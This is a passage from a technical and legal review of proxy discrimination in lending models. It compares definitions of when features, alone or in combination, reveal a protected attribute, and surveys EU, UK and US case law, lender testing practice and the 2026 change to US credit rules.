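Dutta and colleagues' measure depends on a causal model that few auditors will have. It also assumes that none of the features influences T. This is reasonable for race but doubtful for immigrant status, because education and knowledge of a language can affect whether someone migrates. Even with the right model, the calculation can be slow, since each additional hidden factor doubles the number of divisions to check, and 20 factors produce more than a million.

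Someone must also decide which features are critical. Dutta and colleagues take this decision as given and say it requires human judgement, with help from lawyers and social scientists. The choice can determine the result. In Example 1, with the same model and applicants, the non-exempt disparity is zero if the coding test is critical and equals the total disparity of 1 bit if no feature is critical.

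The exemption is also all or nothing. Any decision that depends only on critical features has zero non-exempt disparity, however much weight it gives them. An employer could therefore rely on a biased coding test far more than the job justifies, and the measure would still be zero. Capping each variable's influence, as Ayres proposed, would address this problem.

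## Should proxy status belong to one feature or to a set?

Dutta and colleagues sort features into sets, but lenders usually keep or delete one column at a time. The difference matters when a feature gives no information about the protected attribute by itself. If home language is uninformative about immigrant status until an observer knows the country, it is unclear what counts as the proxy. Tschantz lists three possibilities without choosing among them: language is a proxy on its own, language is a proxy given country, or language and country are jointly a proxy.

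### Three definitions

Each possibility corresponds to one of the quantities from the loan example. Capacity is a matter of degree, so each definition also needs a threshold, c.

Under the single-feature definition, P is a proxy if I(P;T) ≥ c. P's status depends only on P, T and the population, so it stays the same when the lender changes the rest of its model. This definition also fits how people talk about postcodes and race, and it gives the lender a list of columns to examine.

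Under the conditional definition, P is a proxy given X′ if I(P;T|X′) ≥ c. A lender that already has X′ needs to know this conditional mutual information when deciding whether to collect P.

Under the joint definition, a set of features S is a proxy if I(S;T) ≥ c. A model receives all its inputs at once, so this definition comes closest to capturing what the model could infer. Ceccon and colleagues give the example of browsing history, a combination of features that can reveal a person's gender. Weerts and colleagues call such a set a complex proxy and call a single feature linked to the attribute a simple proxy.

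The table applies the definitions to earlier examples, with an arbitrary threshold of 0.1 bits.

| P and the other input | P on its own | P given the other input | Both jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and X₁ in the XOR example | No (0) | Yes (1) | Yes (1) |
| Language and country, equal countries | No (0) | Yes (0.21) | Yes (0.21) |
| Language and country, B four times larger | No (0.05) | Yes (0.21) | Yes (0.21) |
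| French or English, and US or Canada | No (0.003) | No (0.008) | No (0.04) |
| Two exact copies of T | Yes (1) | No (0) | Yes (1) |
| Two readings of T, each 90% accurate | Yes (0.53) | Yes (0.21) | Yes (0.74) |
| Application date and postcode | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (0.19) |

The single-feature and conditional definitions give opposite results for XOR and for exact copies. The joint definition counts both as proxies, but it also counts the pair of application date and postcode as one, even though the date adds no information about group (assuming it is unrelated to both postcode and group).

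### What a single-feature test leaves in place

Sharma's test for simple proxies flags a feature if members of a group are concentrated in some part of its range. The lender then adds a correction to the flagged feature instead of deleting it. The lender trains a model to compute this correction from the applicant's other features, so that the adjusted feature reveals less about group membership.

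Sharma tried this on simulated data in which two of the other columns were jointly related to the group, although the test flagged neither. The adjustment reduced the test statistic by 35% to 72%, and every flagged feature then passed. When the original feature was a strong predictor of the outcome, the adjusted one kept 68% to 90% of its contribution to accuracy.

The adjustment does not change joint capacity, however. If g(X′) is the correction, the adjusted feature is P + g(X′). Anyone who has the other features and knows g can subtract the correction and recover P exactly, so

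I(P + g(X′), X′; T) = I(P, X′; T).

The lender's model also receives the other features, so a flexible enough model could learn to undo at least part of the correction. Similarly, P = T xor X₁ hides T only from someone who doesn't have X₁. Sharma aims only to reduce what each feature reveals by itself, and the method can do that without reducing what the model could infer.

Someone who defends the single-feature definition by treating every combination as a feature, and testing each one separately, is in effect using the joint definition. The approach also requires many tests, because 30 inputs have 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and more than a billion subsets in all.

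### Verdicts that depend on the other inputs

In the XOR example, P's association with T rises from 0 to 1 bit when the lender adds X₁, so P becomes a proxy under the conditional definition. If the lender later imports an old database that includes a copy of T, the conditional association falls back to 0 and P is no longer a proxy.

It is reasonable for the verdict to change when the lender adds X₁, because the model can then infer something it could not infer before. The change back when the lender adds the copy of T is harder to defend, because the model then has two ways to recover the attribute instead of one.

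The conditional definition also treats the members of a combination alike, whether they are P and X₁ or language and country. With two equal countries, country given language provides the same 0.21 bits about immigrant status as language given country. Under this definition, country is therefore as much a proxy for immigrant status as language is, though few people would describe it that way.

Both features could be called proxies, because deleting either would break the combination. But a lender may need the country to apply the right tax rules and have no comparable need for the language. Conditional association does not measure that difference, and it can also differ between features for reasons unrelated to the features themselves. For example, if the lender stores X₁ twice, each copy's conditional association falls to 0, while P's stays at 1 bit.

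### Large sets and minimal sets

The joint definition has the opposite problem, because adding inputs can never reduce joint capacity. Suppose each of many features matches T for 60% of people in both groups, with independent errors. One such feature provides 0.03 bits of information about T, but a majority vote of 25 features matches T for 85% of people, and a vote of 101 matches it for 98%.

A rich enough set of inputs will therefore almost always qualify as a proxy. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, warn that prohibiting the use of any set that predicts the attribute would rule out most machine-learned models. Calling such a set a proxy may still be correct, since a model with those inputs could recover the attribute, but it gives an auditor little help in deciding where to look.

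A natural fix is to count only minimal sets, which reach the threshold but have no smaller subset that does. This removes the application date from the earlier pair and leaves postcode as a simple proxy. In the XOR example, the only minimal set is {P, X₁}.

Minimal sets also handle exact copies well. Each copy is a minimal set, and the pair is not minimal because either copy is enough. To prevent the model from reaching the threshold, the lender must delete at least one feature from every minimal set. That means deleting both copies of T, but only one of the two features in the XOR example. If the lender has stored X₁ twice, there are two minimal sets, and the lender can delete either P or both copies of X₁.

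Near-copies are more awkward. With five independent readings of T, each 90% accurate, the minimal sets depend heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Minimal sets | Readings the lender must delete |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 5 single readings | 5 |
| 0.6 bits | 10 pairs | 4 |
| 0.8 bits | 10 triples | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 bits turns five simple proxies into ten complex ones, each a pair of readings. These pairs look like XOR combinations, although each reading is informative by itself.

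A low threshold can hide a combination instead. When country B is four times larger, language alone gives 0.05 bits. At a threshold of 0.04 bits, language is a minimal set by itself, so the auditor's list would omit the pair of language and country, even though the pair gives four times as much information.

The list can also be too long to use. If any 15 of 30 interchangeable features were enough to reach the threshold, the list would contain 155 million minimal sets. The repair works best when a few features carry most of the information.

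### Features that reveal the attribute in some context

Another approach treats a single feature as the proxy but lets the context vary. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines a proxy using logic rather than probability. The definition starts from background knowledge, a set of rules that every real person satisfies. A feature q is a proxy for an attribute p if, in some context, a value of q determines the value of p. The context cannot mention q or p or determine p by itself, and at least one real person must fit it.

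One example uses a simplified version of the German Credit dataset, a collection of loan records. In this version, no single woman borrows to buy a car. An applicant who wants a car loan could be a man or a woman, but one who is also single must be a man. Marital status is therefore a proxy for gender among people who want car loans. Likewise, the purpose of the loan is a proxy for gender among single people.

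The definition requires only that some suitable context exists, so it works sensibly for both XOR and exact copies. P reveals T in the context X₁ = 0, and each copy of T reveals it with no context. The second copy does not change this, because the auditor can leave it out of the context.

The definition is less suited to noisy data. Nothing in the invented countries counts as a proxy under it, because some immigrants there speak the main language and some non-immigrants do not. The German rule is also fragile, because single women do borrow for cars and one such record would remove the rule.

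Allowing any logical statement as a context also lets irrelevant features count as proxies. Suppose the data contains a copy of T and records the same random coin flip in two columns. If the context is all applicants whose second coin column agrees with the copy of T, then the first coin column reveals T, so a coin flip qualifies as a proxy. Restricting contexts to lists of feature values, such as "borrows for a car", would prevent this.

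Sonna and Grastien use sets when they turn from features to decisions. They explain a decision by a minimal list of facts about the applicant that guarantees it, whatever the applicant's other features are. In their example, the model rates a man called Yahya as a good credit risk based on five facts, including that he is single and borrowing for a car. Gender is not on the list, but every real applicant who fits it is male. Sonna and Grastien therefore call the whole list a factor of proxy discrimination.

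They also prove that proxies undermine the usual test for bias, which changes only the protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. Changing Yahya's gender produces a single woman who wants a car loan, an applicant the background knowledge rules out. Two models could make the same decision for every real applicant and differ only on her, and then one could pass the test and the other fail it.

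Finding a proxy does not settle whether the decision was fair. The model also approves women who are not single but match Yahya on the other facts apart from the purpose of the loan. Sonna and Grastien therefore judge his treatment fair.

### Proxies that the model builds

Datta and colleagues look for proxies in the model's intermediate calculations as well as in its inputs. Their search splits the model's program into an intermediate calculation and everything after it. It reports proxy use if the intermediate result is closely associated with T and changing that result can change the decision.

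In a balanced version of one of their examples, a bank checks whether applicants live in mostly white postcodes. It lends to applicants from those postcodes only if they are keen to borrow, and to other applicants only if they are not. If half of each racial group is keen, approval is not associated with race, just as in the job advertisement example. But one step of the program sorts people by race, and the decision depends on the result. By contrast, a bank that selected a mixture of postcodes unrelated to race would not be using a proxy, even though it could infer race from its data.

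*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) applies the same definition to a shop that could infer pregnancy from its customers' purchases. The paper allows the shop to have this information but requires it to behave as though it did not.

Their definition requires that T be predictable from the intermediate result and that the result be predictable from T. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals which room a person uses, and therefore their sex, but their sex is not enough to predict the number. Under this definition, the locker room is a proxy for sex but the locker number is not.

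For imperfect proxies, Datta and colleagues divide the mutual information by the joint uncertainty:

d(P,T) = I(P;T) / H(P,T).

If 100 people, half of them women, each have their own locker, the locker room scores 1 and the locker number scores 0.15. Both give the full 1 bit of information about sex, but the number also carries 5.6 bits unrelated to sex.

Tschantz finds this counterintuitive, because a proxy is meant to predict the target, not the reverse. Datta and colleagues reply that it is more precise to say the locker number can yield a proxy, because a program can use it to compute the locker room.

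Their reply explains why the definition doesn't count every rich dataset as a proxy. A set of features can make a proxy possible, but the proxy itself is what the model computes from them. In the XOR example, the pair of inputs scores 0.5, while the calculation P xor X₁ scores 1. In the example with two equal countries, language and country together score 0.12, while a calculation that checks whether a household speaks its country's main language scores 0.30.

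Finding such a calculation requires access to the program, because Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four plausible conditions:

- A model uses T if T is an input that influences its output.
- This remains true if the model computes T from other inputs instead.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model does not use T if its inputs are independent of T.

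The XOR example shows the conflict. Suppose a model receives P, X₁ and T and outputs T xor P. By the first condition, it uses T. If it instead computes T as P xor X₁, its output is (P xor X₁) xor P, and by the second condition it still uses T. But the two appearances of P cancel, leaving X₁, so the output does not depend on P and we can remove P by the third condition. The remaining model's only input is X₁, which is independent of T, so by the fourth condition the model does not use T.

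Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by examining how the program is written. They would flag a program that computes P xor X₁ and then cancels P, but not one that returns X₁ directly, although the two always give the same output. Examining the code helps find where a model constructs a proxy, but it makes the result depend on details that have no effect on applicants. They also acknowledge that their search can miss many calculations that each have little influence but have a large influence together.

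### Dividing joint capacity among features

An auditor who finds a large joint capacity may still want a score for each feature. One way to calculate it is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. The auditor considers every possible order of adding the features one at a time, and each feature's score is its average increase in joint capacity across those orders. The scores always add up to the joint capacity of the full set.

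*The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1. In the XOR example, whichever feature is added second receives all the credit, so each averages one half. Two exact copies of T also average one half each, because whichever is added first receives all the credit.

If the lender stores X₁ twice, the three features can arrive in six orders. P receives the credit in the four orders where at least one copy of X₁ arrives before it. Each copy receives the credit only in the one order where P arrives first and that copy second. The shares are therefore 2/3 for P and 1/6 for each copy.

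This method gives a feature zero only if the feature adds nothing to any subset of the others, so it detects both XOR relationships and copies. Pries and colleagues tested 468 ways of scoring features on XOR data. Only 13 gave the expected shares, 421 failed, and the rest produced no result. Their own method passed all their tests, which is unsurprising because they based the tests on properties they had already proved for it. The failures on XOR are still a reason for caution when using importance scores to look for proxies.

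It is tempting to interpret the shares as degrees of responsibility, but equal shares can have very different practical meanings:

| Features | Shapley shares | Capacity after deleting one |
|---|---|---|
| P and X₁ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0, whichever is deleted |
| Two copies of T | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1, whichever is deleted |
| P and two copies of X₁ | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 | 0 without P; 1 without either copy |

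Copying a column also changes the shares without changing what the model can infer. With ten copies of X₁, P's share rises to 10/11 and each copy's falls below 0.01. An auditor who ignored shares below 0.01 would overlook X₁, although the ten copies together account for 1/11 of the capacity.

Averaging over every order also ignores the order in which the features were added. If a lender had collected P for years and then added X₁, the decision to add X₁ created the capacity, and a reviewer could reasonably assign that decision all the responsibility, whatever the Shapley shares. The shares also describe the data, not the model, which may use neither feature. They divide a total fairly among features that have no history, but responsibility depends on who added a feature, why, and how the model uses it.

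Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, divide a measure of discrimination instead of capacity. They score a set of features S by multiplying three quantities:

Red(Y:S,T) × I(S;T) × I(S;T|Y).

The score for a set of features S depends on three quantities: the information about the outcome that S shares with the protected attribute, the association between S and the attribute, and the association that remains among people with the same outcome. The score is zero if any of these is zero. The Shapley value then divides the score for all the features among the individual ones.

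They applied this to 5,334 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with race as the protected attribute and rearrest within two years as the outcome. The accuracy column uses a separate measure. It shows each feature's share of the features' total contribution to predicting rearrest.

| Feature | Discrimination score (millionths) | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.1 | 0.018 |
| Number of prior offences | 5.0 | 0.036 |
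| Length of stay in custody | 2.3 | 0.018 |
| Gender | 1.7 | 0.004 |
| Severity of charge | 1.4 | 0.002 |

Age and prior offences account for about two-thirds of the discrimination score. When Khodadadian and colleagues retrained a classifier, leaving out one feature each time, the difference between its predictions for Black and white defendants shrank most when they left out either of these two. But prior offences also had the highest accuracy score. They therefore subtract from the accuracy score a multiple of the discrimination score, which the user must choose.

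Their score does not measure capacity. In Tschantz's XOR example, the outcome is T itself, so people with the same outcome all have the same T. The third quantity is therefore zero, and so is the score, even for a perfect copy of T. Their method also assumes faithfulness, which XOR violates.

### What the label is for

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Hellman (2025) doubts that usage alone can identify the correct definition of a proxy. People use the word for statistical links, for links that past discrimination created, and for features that someone deliberately chose to select a group. Hellman considers all three uses plausible and argues that the choice among them depends on the purpose of the label. In discrimination, the purpose is to decide when to treat use of a feature as use of the protected attribute.

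Hellman writes of "a feature, or combination of features" and does not try to settle which should count as the proxy. But the same test helps to choose between Tschantz's options. If country counted as a proxy for immigrant status, a lender would have to justify using it even to choose a loan's currency. If the combination of language and country counted instead, the lender would have to justify only calculations that combined the two.

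For that purpose, it is better to start with the joint definition, use minimal sets to narrow the search, and inspect the model to find out whether it combines the features. The single-feature definition is still useful as a quick check for obvious proxies, and the conditional definition for estimating what a new column would add, but neither is enough by itself to show that a feature is not a proxy.

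## How courts, regulators and lenders treat combinations of features

Courts and regulators often have to decide whether treating people differently because of one fact amounts to treating them differently because of a protected attribute. They developed their tests mostly for single criteria, such as pregnancy or a retirement age. It is less clear how those tests apply when two facts reveal a protected attribute only in combination.

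Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected attribute, and indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A lender can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, but it can almost never justify direct discrimination. The corresponding American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact, but disparate treatment generally requires an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification by the attribute. Weerts and colleagues point out that European law requires neither, so a model can discriminate directly even if nobody meant it to.

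A model can learn to use a combination of features in training without anyone choosing it. If European law treats that combination as equivalent to a protected attribute, the lender cannot defend its use by showing that it improves predictions. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the EU's highest court ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps predict claims.

### Inextricable links and the former boys' school

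In EU law, a decision can be directly discriminatory without mentioning the protected attribute if it relies on a criterion with an "inextricable link" to that attribute. An employer that rejects a candidate for being pregnant discriminates on grounds of sex, even though most women are not pregnant. Weerts and colleagues divide such a claim into capacity, which requires the criterion to have an inextricable link to the attribute, and use, which requires it to significantly influence the worse outcome, though it need not be the main cause.

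They argue that several criteria can have this link together. Their example is a school that once admitted only boys and later became co-educational. Having attended the school is not inextricably linked to sex, because many of its graduates are now women. But a requirement that applicants attended the school and are above a certain age can be, if only men could have attended at the time. With invented figures for 1,000 job applicants:

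| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the school, aged 50 or over | 20 | 0 |
| Attended the school, under 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Attended another school | 440 | 460 |

Men make up 60% of the school's graduates but all of its older graduates. A statistical audit could easily overlook this. Because only 20 of the 1,000 applicants meet the requirement, attendance and age together give only 0.02 bits of information about sex if age is unrelated to sex among the other applicants. This is far below the 0.1-bit threshold used earlier to compare definitions.

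No court has settled how complex a proxy may be. Weerts and colleagues think judges will probably accept at least a limited set of combinations of features as proxies. A harder case is location data precise enough to show whether someone used the men's or the women's toilets in a building. Neither coordinate alone would normally reveal this, and an advertising model could respond to the pattern even if no one had described it.

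They also infer from the cases that the link has to be deterministic, not just probable, although no court has said so explicitly. Judges often ask whether the claimant would have been treated better but for the protected attribute. If they are right about the link, direct discrimination could cover the XOR example, because P and X₁ together determine T, and a different T would have produced a different P. It would probably not cover the combination of language and country, because 22% of the households that speak the minority language in each invented country are not immigrant. Noisy combinations like this one are more likely in real data than exact ones. For these, a claimant would have to allege indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify.

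### Exact correspondence in James v Eastleigh

British courts have used a stricter test, which requires an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the attribute. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the attribute, but it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The standard authority is *James v Eastleigh*, a 1990 case about a swimming pool that was free for people who had reached the state retirement age. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so between 60 and 64 only men had to pay.

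The pool's rule used a single criterion, but retirement status corresponds exactly to sex only at certain ages. Suppose 100 men and 100 women in each of three age bands use the pool:

| Age | Men who pay | Women who pay | Men who enter free | Women who enter free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 to 64 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 65 and over | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| All ages | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

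Across all ages, whether a swimmer pays predicts their sex correctly two times in three and provides 0.08 bits of information about it. Once age is known, payment provides 0.33 bits, all from the middle age band, where it identifies sex with certainty. The link between payment and sex in *James* therefore depended on age. The law already accepts that a criterion can stand in for sex within one subgroup and not elsewhere, so accepting that a combination of features can do so is a smaller step than it first appears.

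The school requirement fits the British test less well. It excludes 980 of the 1,000 applicants, including 480 men who went to other schools or are too young. Because the people at a disadvantage are not all women, the requirement does not meet a literal reading of exact correspondence. A model that marked down older graduates of the school would easily meet the test, since it would disadvantage only men.

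The EU court has been more flexible. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, philosophical or political signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban limited to large, conspicuous signs could be. The second ban also affects people who wear large signs for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the European test is broader than exact correspondence, but the judgment gives no measure of how close the link has to be.

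### Country of birth and language in EU law

In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a lender's use of country of birth. Ismar Huskic, who was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina and had been a Danish citizen since 2000, applied with his Danish-born partner for a loan to buy a used car. Their driving licences showed where they were born but not their nationality. The lender asked Huskic for a copy of his passport or residence permit, as it did with anyone born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, but did not ask his partner. Denmark's Equal Treatment Board awarded him compensation for indirect discrimination. A district court upheld the award but considered the discrimination direct.

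The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed with both. It said that ethnicity is marked by shared nationality, religion, language, and cultural and traditional origins and backgrounds. Country of birth might be another relevant factor, but it could not replace all of these, and judges could not presume that each state has "one, and only one, ethnic origin". The court also rejected the claim of indirect discrimination, because the company's rule applied to everyone born outside the listed countries and did not single out people of a particular ethnic origin.

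Based on the judgment, Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept birth in Laos as inextricably linked to race, even though all 23 people born there in one US dataset were in the same racial category.

The judgment leaves open what would happen if a lender combined country of birth with language. Language is on the Court's list of factors, so the combination comes closer to its idea of ethnic origin than birthplace alone. A Swedish speaker born in Finland probably belongs to the country's Swedish-speaking minority, which neither fact shows alone. But the Court also said that ethnic origin depends on subjective factors, and it did not say how many factors are enough. A claimant could reasonably argue that *Jyske Finans* rules out only single criteria, but the judgment does not establish that country and language together are a proxy for ethnic origin. EU law on ethnic discrimination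 also does not cover different treatment based on nationality, so showing that the pair identifies immigrants would not be enough.

A later case makes the argument somewhat easier. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025) concerned a Danish law that required plans to reduce public family housing in disadvantaged neighbourhoods where more than half of the residents were "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". The Court repeated that nationality or country of birth is not enough by itself to establish ethnic origin. But it said that a criterion covering several ethnic origins can still have an inseparable link to ethnicity, and that documents from the drafting of the law can help to establish this.

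The Court also compared these neighbourhoods with others in a similar socio-economic situation but with fewer immigrants. This conditional comparison holds the law's other criteria fixed to isolate the effect of the immigrant share. The Court restated that indirect discrimination need not disadvantage people of only one ethnic origin, which weakens one of the arguments that defeated Huskic. It left the Danish court to decide whether the law discriminated, directly or indirectly.

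### Language and community in Hernandez v. New York

The U.S. Supreme Court came closer to the language example in *Hernandez v. New York* (1991). A Brooklyn prosecutor had removed two bilingual potential jurors, saying he doubted they would accept the interpreter's version of Spanish testimony. The defendant argued that speaking Spanish was so closely correlated with ethnicity in New York that excluding people for it would be unconstitutional. The Court did not decide this, because the prosecutor had relied on how the two people answered his questions, not on their language alone. It upheld the trial judge's finding that he had not intended to discriminate.

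In an opinion supported by four of the nine justices, Justice Kennedy suggested that another case might turn out differently. He wrote that, for certain ethnic groups and in some communities, proficiency in a language may be something that "should be treated as a surrogate for race". Whether language is treated this way would then depend on where people live. Kennedy contrasted Brooklyn, where many Latinos spoke fluent Spanish, with a community where a juror happened to speak the same language as a witness but few others did. In the second setting, a court might accept the prosecutor's explanation without suspecting a racial generalisation.

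The opinion supports measuring the association between language and ethnicity in the relevant community. It emphasises how many Latinos speak Spanish, because if many do, excluding Spanish speakers excludes many Latinos. Capacity, or how well language reveals ethnicity, depends instead on how likely a Spanish speaker is to be Latino, which also depends on how many other people speak Spanish.

The case is also a weak precedent for automated decisions. The passage on surrogates did not have majority support, and the constitutional claim required proof that the prosecutor acted because of race. A claimant challenging a model that learns to combine language with location would have to prove that the people who built or used it acted because of race, since the model itself has no intent.

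### What lenders check

For most lenders, a regulator's examination is a more immediate concern than a constitutional case. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) studied how US financial institutions test their models for discrimination. They contacted more than 100 people, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists, and sorted about 38 hours of recordings into themes. The sample did not include smaller institutions or state regulators, and participants may have described their employers' practices too favourably or left things out for legal reasons.

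To avoid disparate treatment, lenders review a model's variables individually, asking whether each has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether it is highly correlated with a protected attribute. A former regulator said that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and models may not use red ones. This practice applies the single-feature definition, so home language and country could both be green based on pooled data, and adding one to a model would not change the other's colour.

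The highest-risk models, such as those that approve or price loans, also undergo a disparate-impact review. The review compares the whole model's results across groups, for example by dividing one group's approval rate by another's, so the lender does not need to know which variables carry the information. If a model computes T from P and X₁ and rejects everyone with T = 1, the difference in approval rates is obvious. The review would still miss a masked disparity like the one in the job advertisement example.

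If the review finds a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most participants in the study by Black and colleagues said their main method was drop-one analysis, in which they retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different variable each time. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works.

Each of the three checks misses different cases. The table assumes that a flexible model uses the listed columns to reject people with T = 1.

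| Check | What it examines | P and X₁ | Two copies of T | Two copies each of P and X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with T | Each variable alone | Misses the proxy | Finds both copies | Misses the proxy |
| Drop-one analysis | Each variable given the others | Finds both variables | Misses both copies | Misses the proxy |
| Approval rates by group | The whole model | Finds the disparity | Finds the disparity | Finds the disparity |

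The case in the last column is the hardest to fix. Each variable passes the correlation check, and removing any one of them changes nothing because its copy remains. The lender can see that the model treats the groups differently but can't use drop-one analysis to fix it. Exact copies of both halves would be unusual, but partial substitutes are common. A few participants described a search that could do better. The lender trains thousands of candidate models with different designs and picks the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Such a search can remove several variables at once.

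Some lenders test much less. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing when a model used ordinary credit data or the usual information on an application form, partly because it was unsure what it would change. Skipping the tests assumes that a model is acceptable if each of its variables is, an assumption that fails in the XOR example.

The way many lenders divide the work makes it harder to find combinations of features that reveal race. They keep demographic data away from the people who build models, so that the builders cannot use race as an input, and have a separate team test for bias. Without that data, the builders cannot check whether an interaction between variables reveals race, so that check falls to the testers, who need the builders to explain how the variables interact. One institution gave its builders an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could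 run it, because enough runs would have revealed demographic information indirectly.

Lenders also use a joint proxy to do the testing. Except for mortgages, they usually lack customers' self-reported race, so they estimate it from surname and place of residence using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Regulators have accepted this method for years. A lender that uses it already knows that two ordinary fields can reveal more about race together than either does alone, even if its variable review considers them separately. Lenders often lack data on other attributes, including national origin, so many could not measure what language and country reveal.

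### The 2026 change to US credit rules

Black and colleagues conducted their interviews before a major change in federal policy. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its results. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) explains that a claimant had to identify a specific policy or practice that caused a statistically significant disparity, and the lender then had to show that the practice was necessary for a legitimate objective. If a court accepted the whole model as the practice, the claimant would not have to work out which variables formed the proxy. A combination of variables would be much harder to challenge if the court required the claimant to identify a particular one.

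The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in April 2026, effective 21 July, that removed the effects test. The bureau's position, summarised in its *12 CFR Part 1002*, is that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Lenders can still be liable if they use neutral criteria as proxies with discriminatory intent, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. A lender could therefore still break the law by deliberately combining language with country to avoid immigrants of a particular national origin. It probably would not if its model found the same combination in training, unless someone knew about it and kept it for that purpose.

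The legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. Mortgage lenders therefore still have a federal reason to compare results across groups, but for car loans and credit cards the obligation may now depend on the state. The CFPB's rule may not last: NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a lawsuit in the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn it, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced another in Massachusetts on 29 October. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself as prohibiting disparate impact, whatever the regulation says, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

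In the meantime, lenders still have a legal reason to review variables one by one, but the rule weakens their reason to test the whole model, which is the check most likely to reveal a combination of features acting as a proxy. Lenders may keep doing both, and the bureau has indicated that they can still analyse proxies and monitor results for different groups. But several people told Black and colleagues that firms do this work because regulators expect it, and a lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

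## Testing a model's inputs for conditional and joint proxies

An auditor can test a model's inputs one at a time, all together, or in selected combinations. Testing them one at a time is quick but misses XOR patterns. Testing them all together can detect these patterns but doesn't show which features form them. Searching through the combinations quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

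### Screening one feature at a time

Weerts and colleagues calculated the mutual information between two protected attributes and the other categorical columns of the Adult dataset, which holds 1994 US census records for 48,842 people. A person's relationship to the head of the household had the highest score for sex, 0.271, and native country had the highest score for race, 0.094.

The relationship column removes 0.39 of the 0.92 bits of uncertainty about a person's sex in these data, or 43%. Weerts and colleagues report the score as 0.271, which can be reproduced from their published counts only with natural logarithms. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, which makes both scores look low.

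The average also doesn't show that the column's information about sex is concentrated in two categories, husbands and wives. All but one of the 19,716 husbands are male, and all but three of the 2,331 wives are female, so these categories identify the sex of 45% of the people almost perfectly. Most of the others belong to categories such as "not in family", which contain similar numbers of men and women.

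Sharma's test, published in November 2026, looks for this kind of concentration. It divides a feature's values into regions, calculates a group's share of the people in each region, and flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold. Each value of a categorical feature is a region. For numeric features, Sharma used ten regions of equal size. The threshold is

Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the number of times by which a region must multiply the odds of belonging to the group. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for one that makes up 20%, and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be far stricter for small groups. A feature would have to multiply the odds by 614 for the 3% group, but by only 4.75 for a group that made up 80% of the population.

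Sharma compared the test with older measures on 10,000 simulated people, 20% of whom belonged to the group. In one feature, the group's share rose smoothly with the feature's value. In another, the group was concentrated in a "local pocket", a single tenth of the range. A third feature had a rare value that applied to 1% of people. The table shows the results at the strongest level of association, with mutual information converted to bits.

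| Feature | Sharma's statistic | Mutual information | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Local pocket | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

Only Sharma's statistic exceeds its threshold of 0.83 for reasons unrelated to the feature's shape. However, the comparison is a little unfair to the other measures. Sharma calculated the AUC for numeric features by ranking people by the feature's raw value, which can detect only a trend. A classifier that learned which tenth contained the group would reach an AUC of about 0.74. Mutual information also gave the local pocket a substantial score and nearly missed only the rare value.

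On the Adult data, Sharma's test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" for being female. It also flagged several countries of birth, including China and the Philippines, as proxies for being an Asian-Pacific Islander. For that group, mutual information gave a higher score to being born in the United States than to being born in those countries. Being born in the United States is common in the data and makes a person less likely to belong to the group.

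The highest of several noisy shares tends to be an overestimate, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval and leaves out values with fewer than 30 records, such as Laos, which has 23.

The test can find a combination of features only if someone has already made it into a column. In the example with two equal countries, language and country would each pass. A combined column recording whether a household speaks a language other than its country's main one would fail, because its highest immigrant share is 78%, above the 68% threshold for a 10% group.

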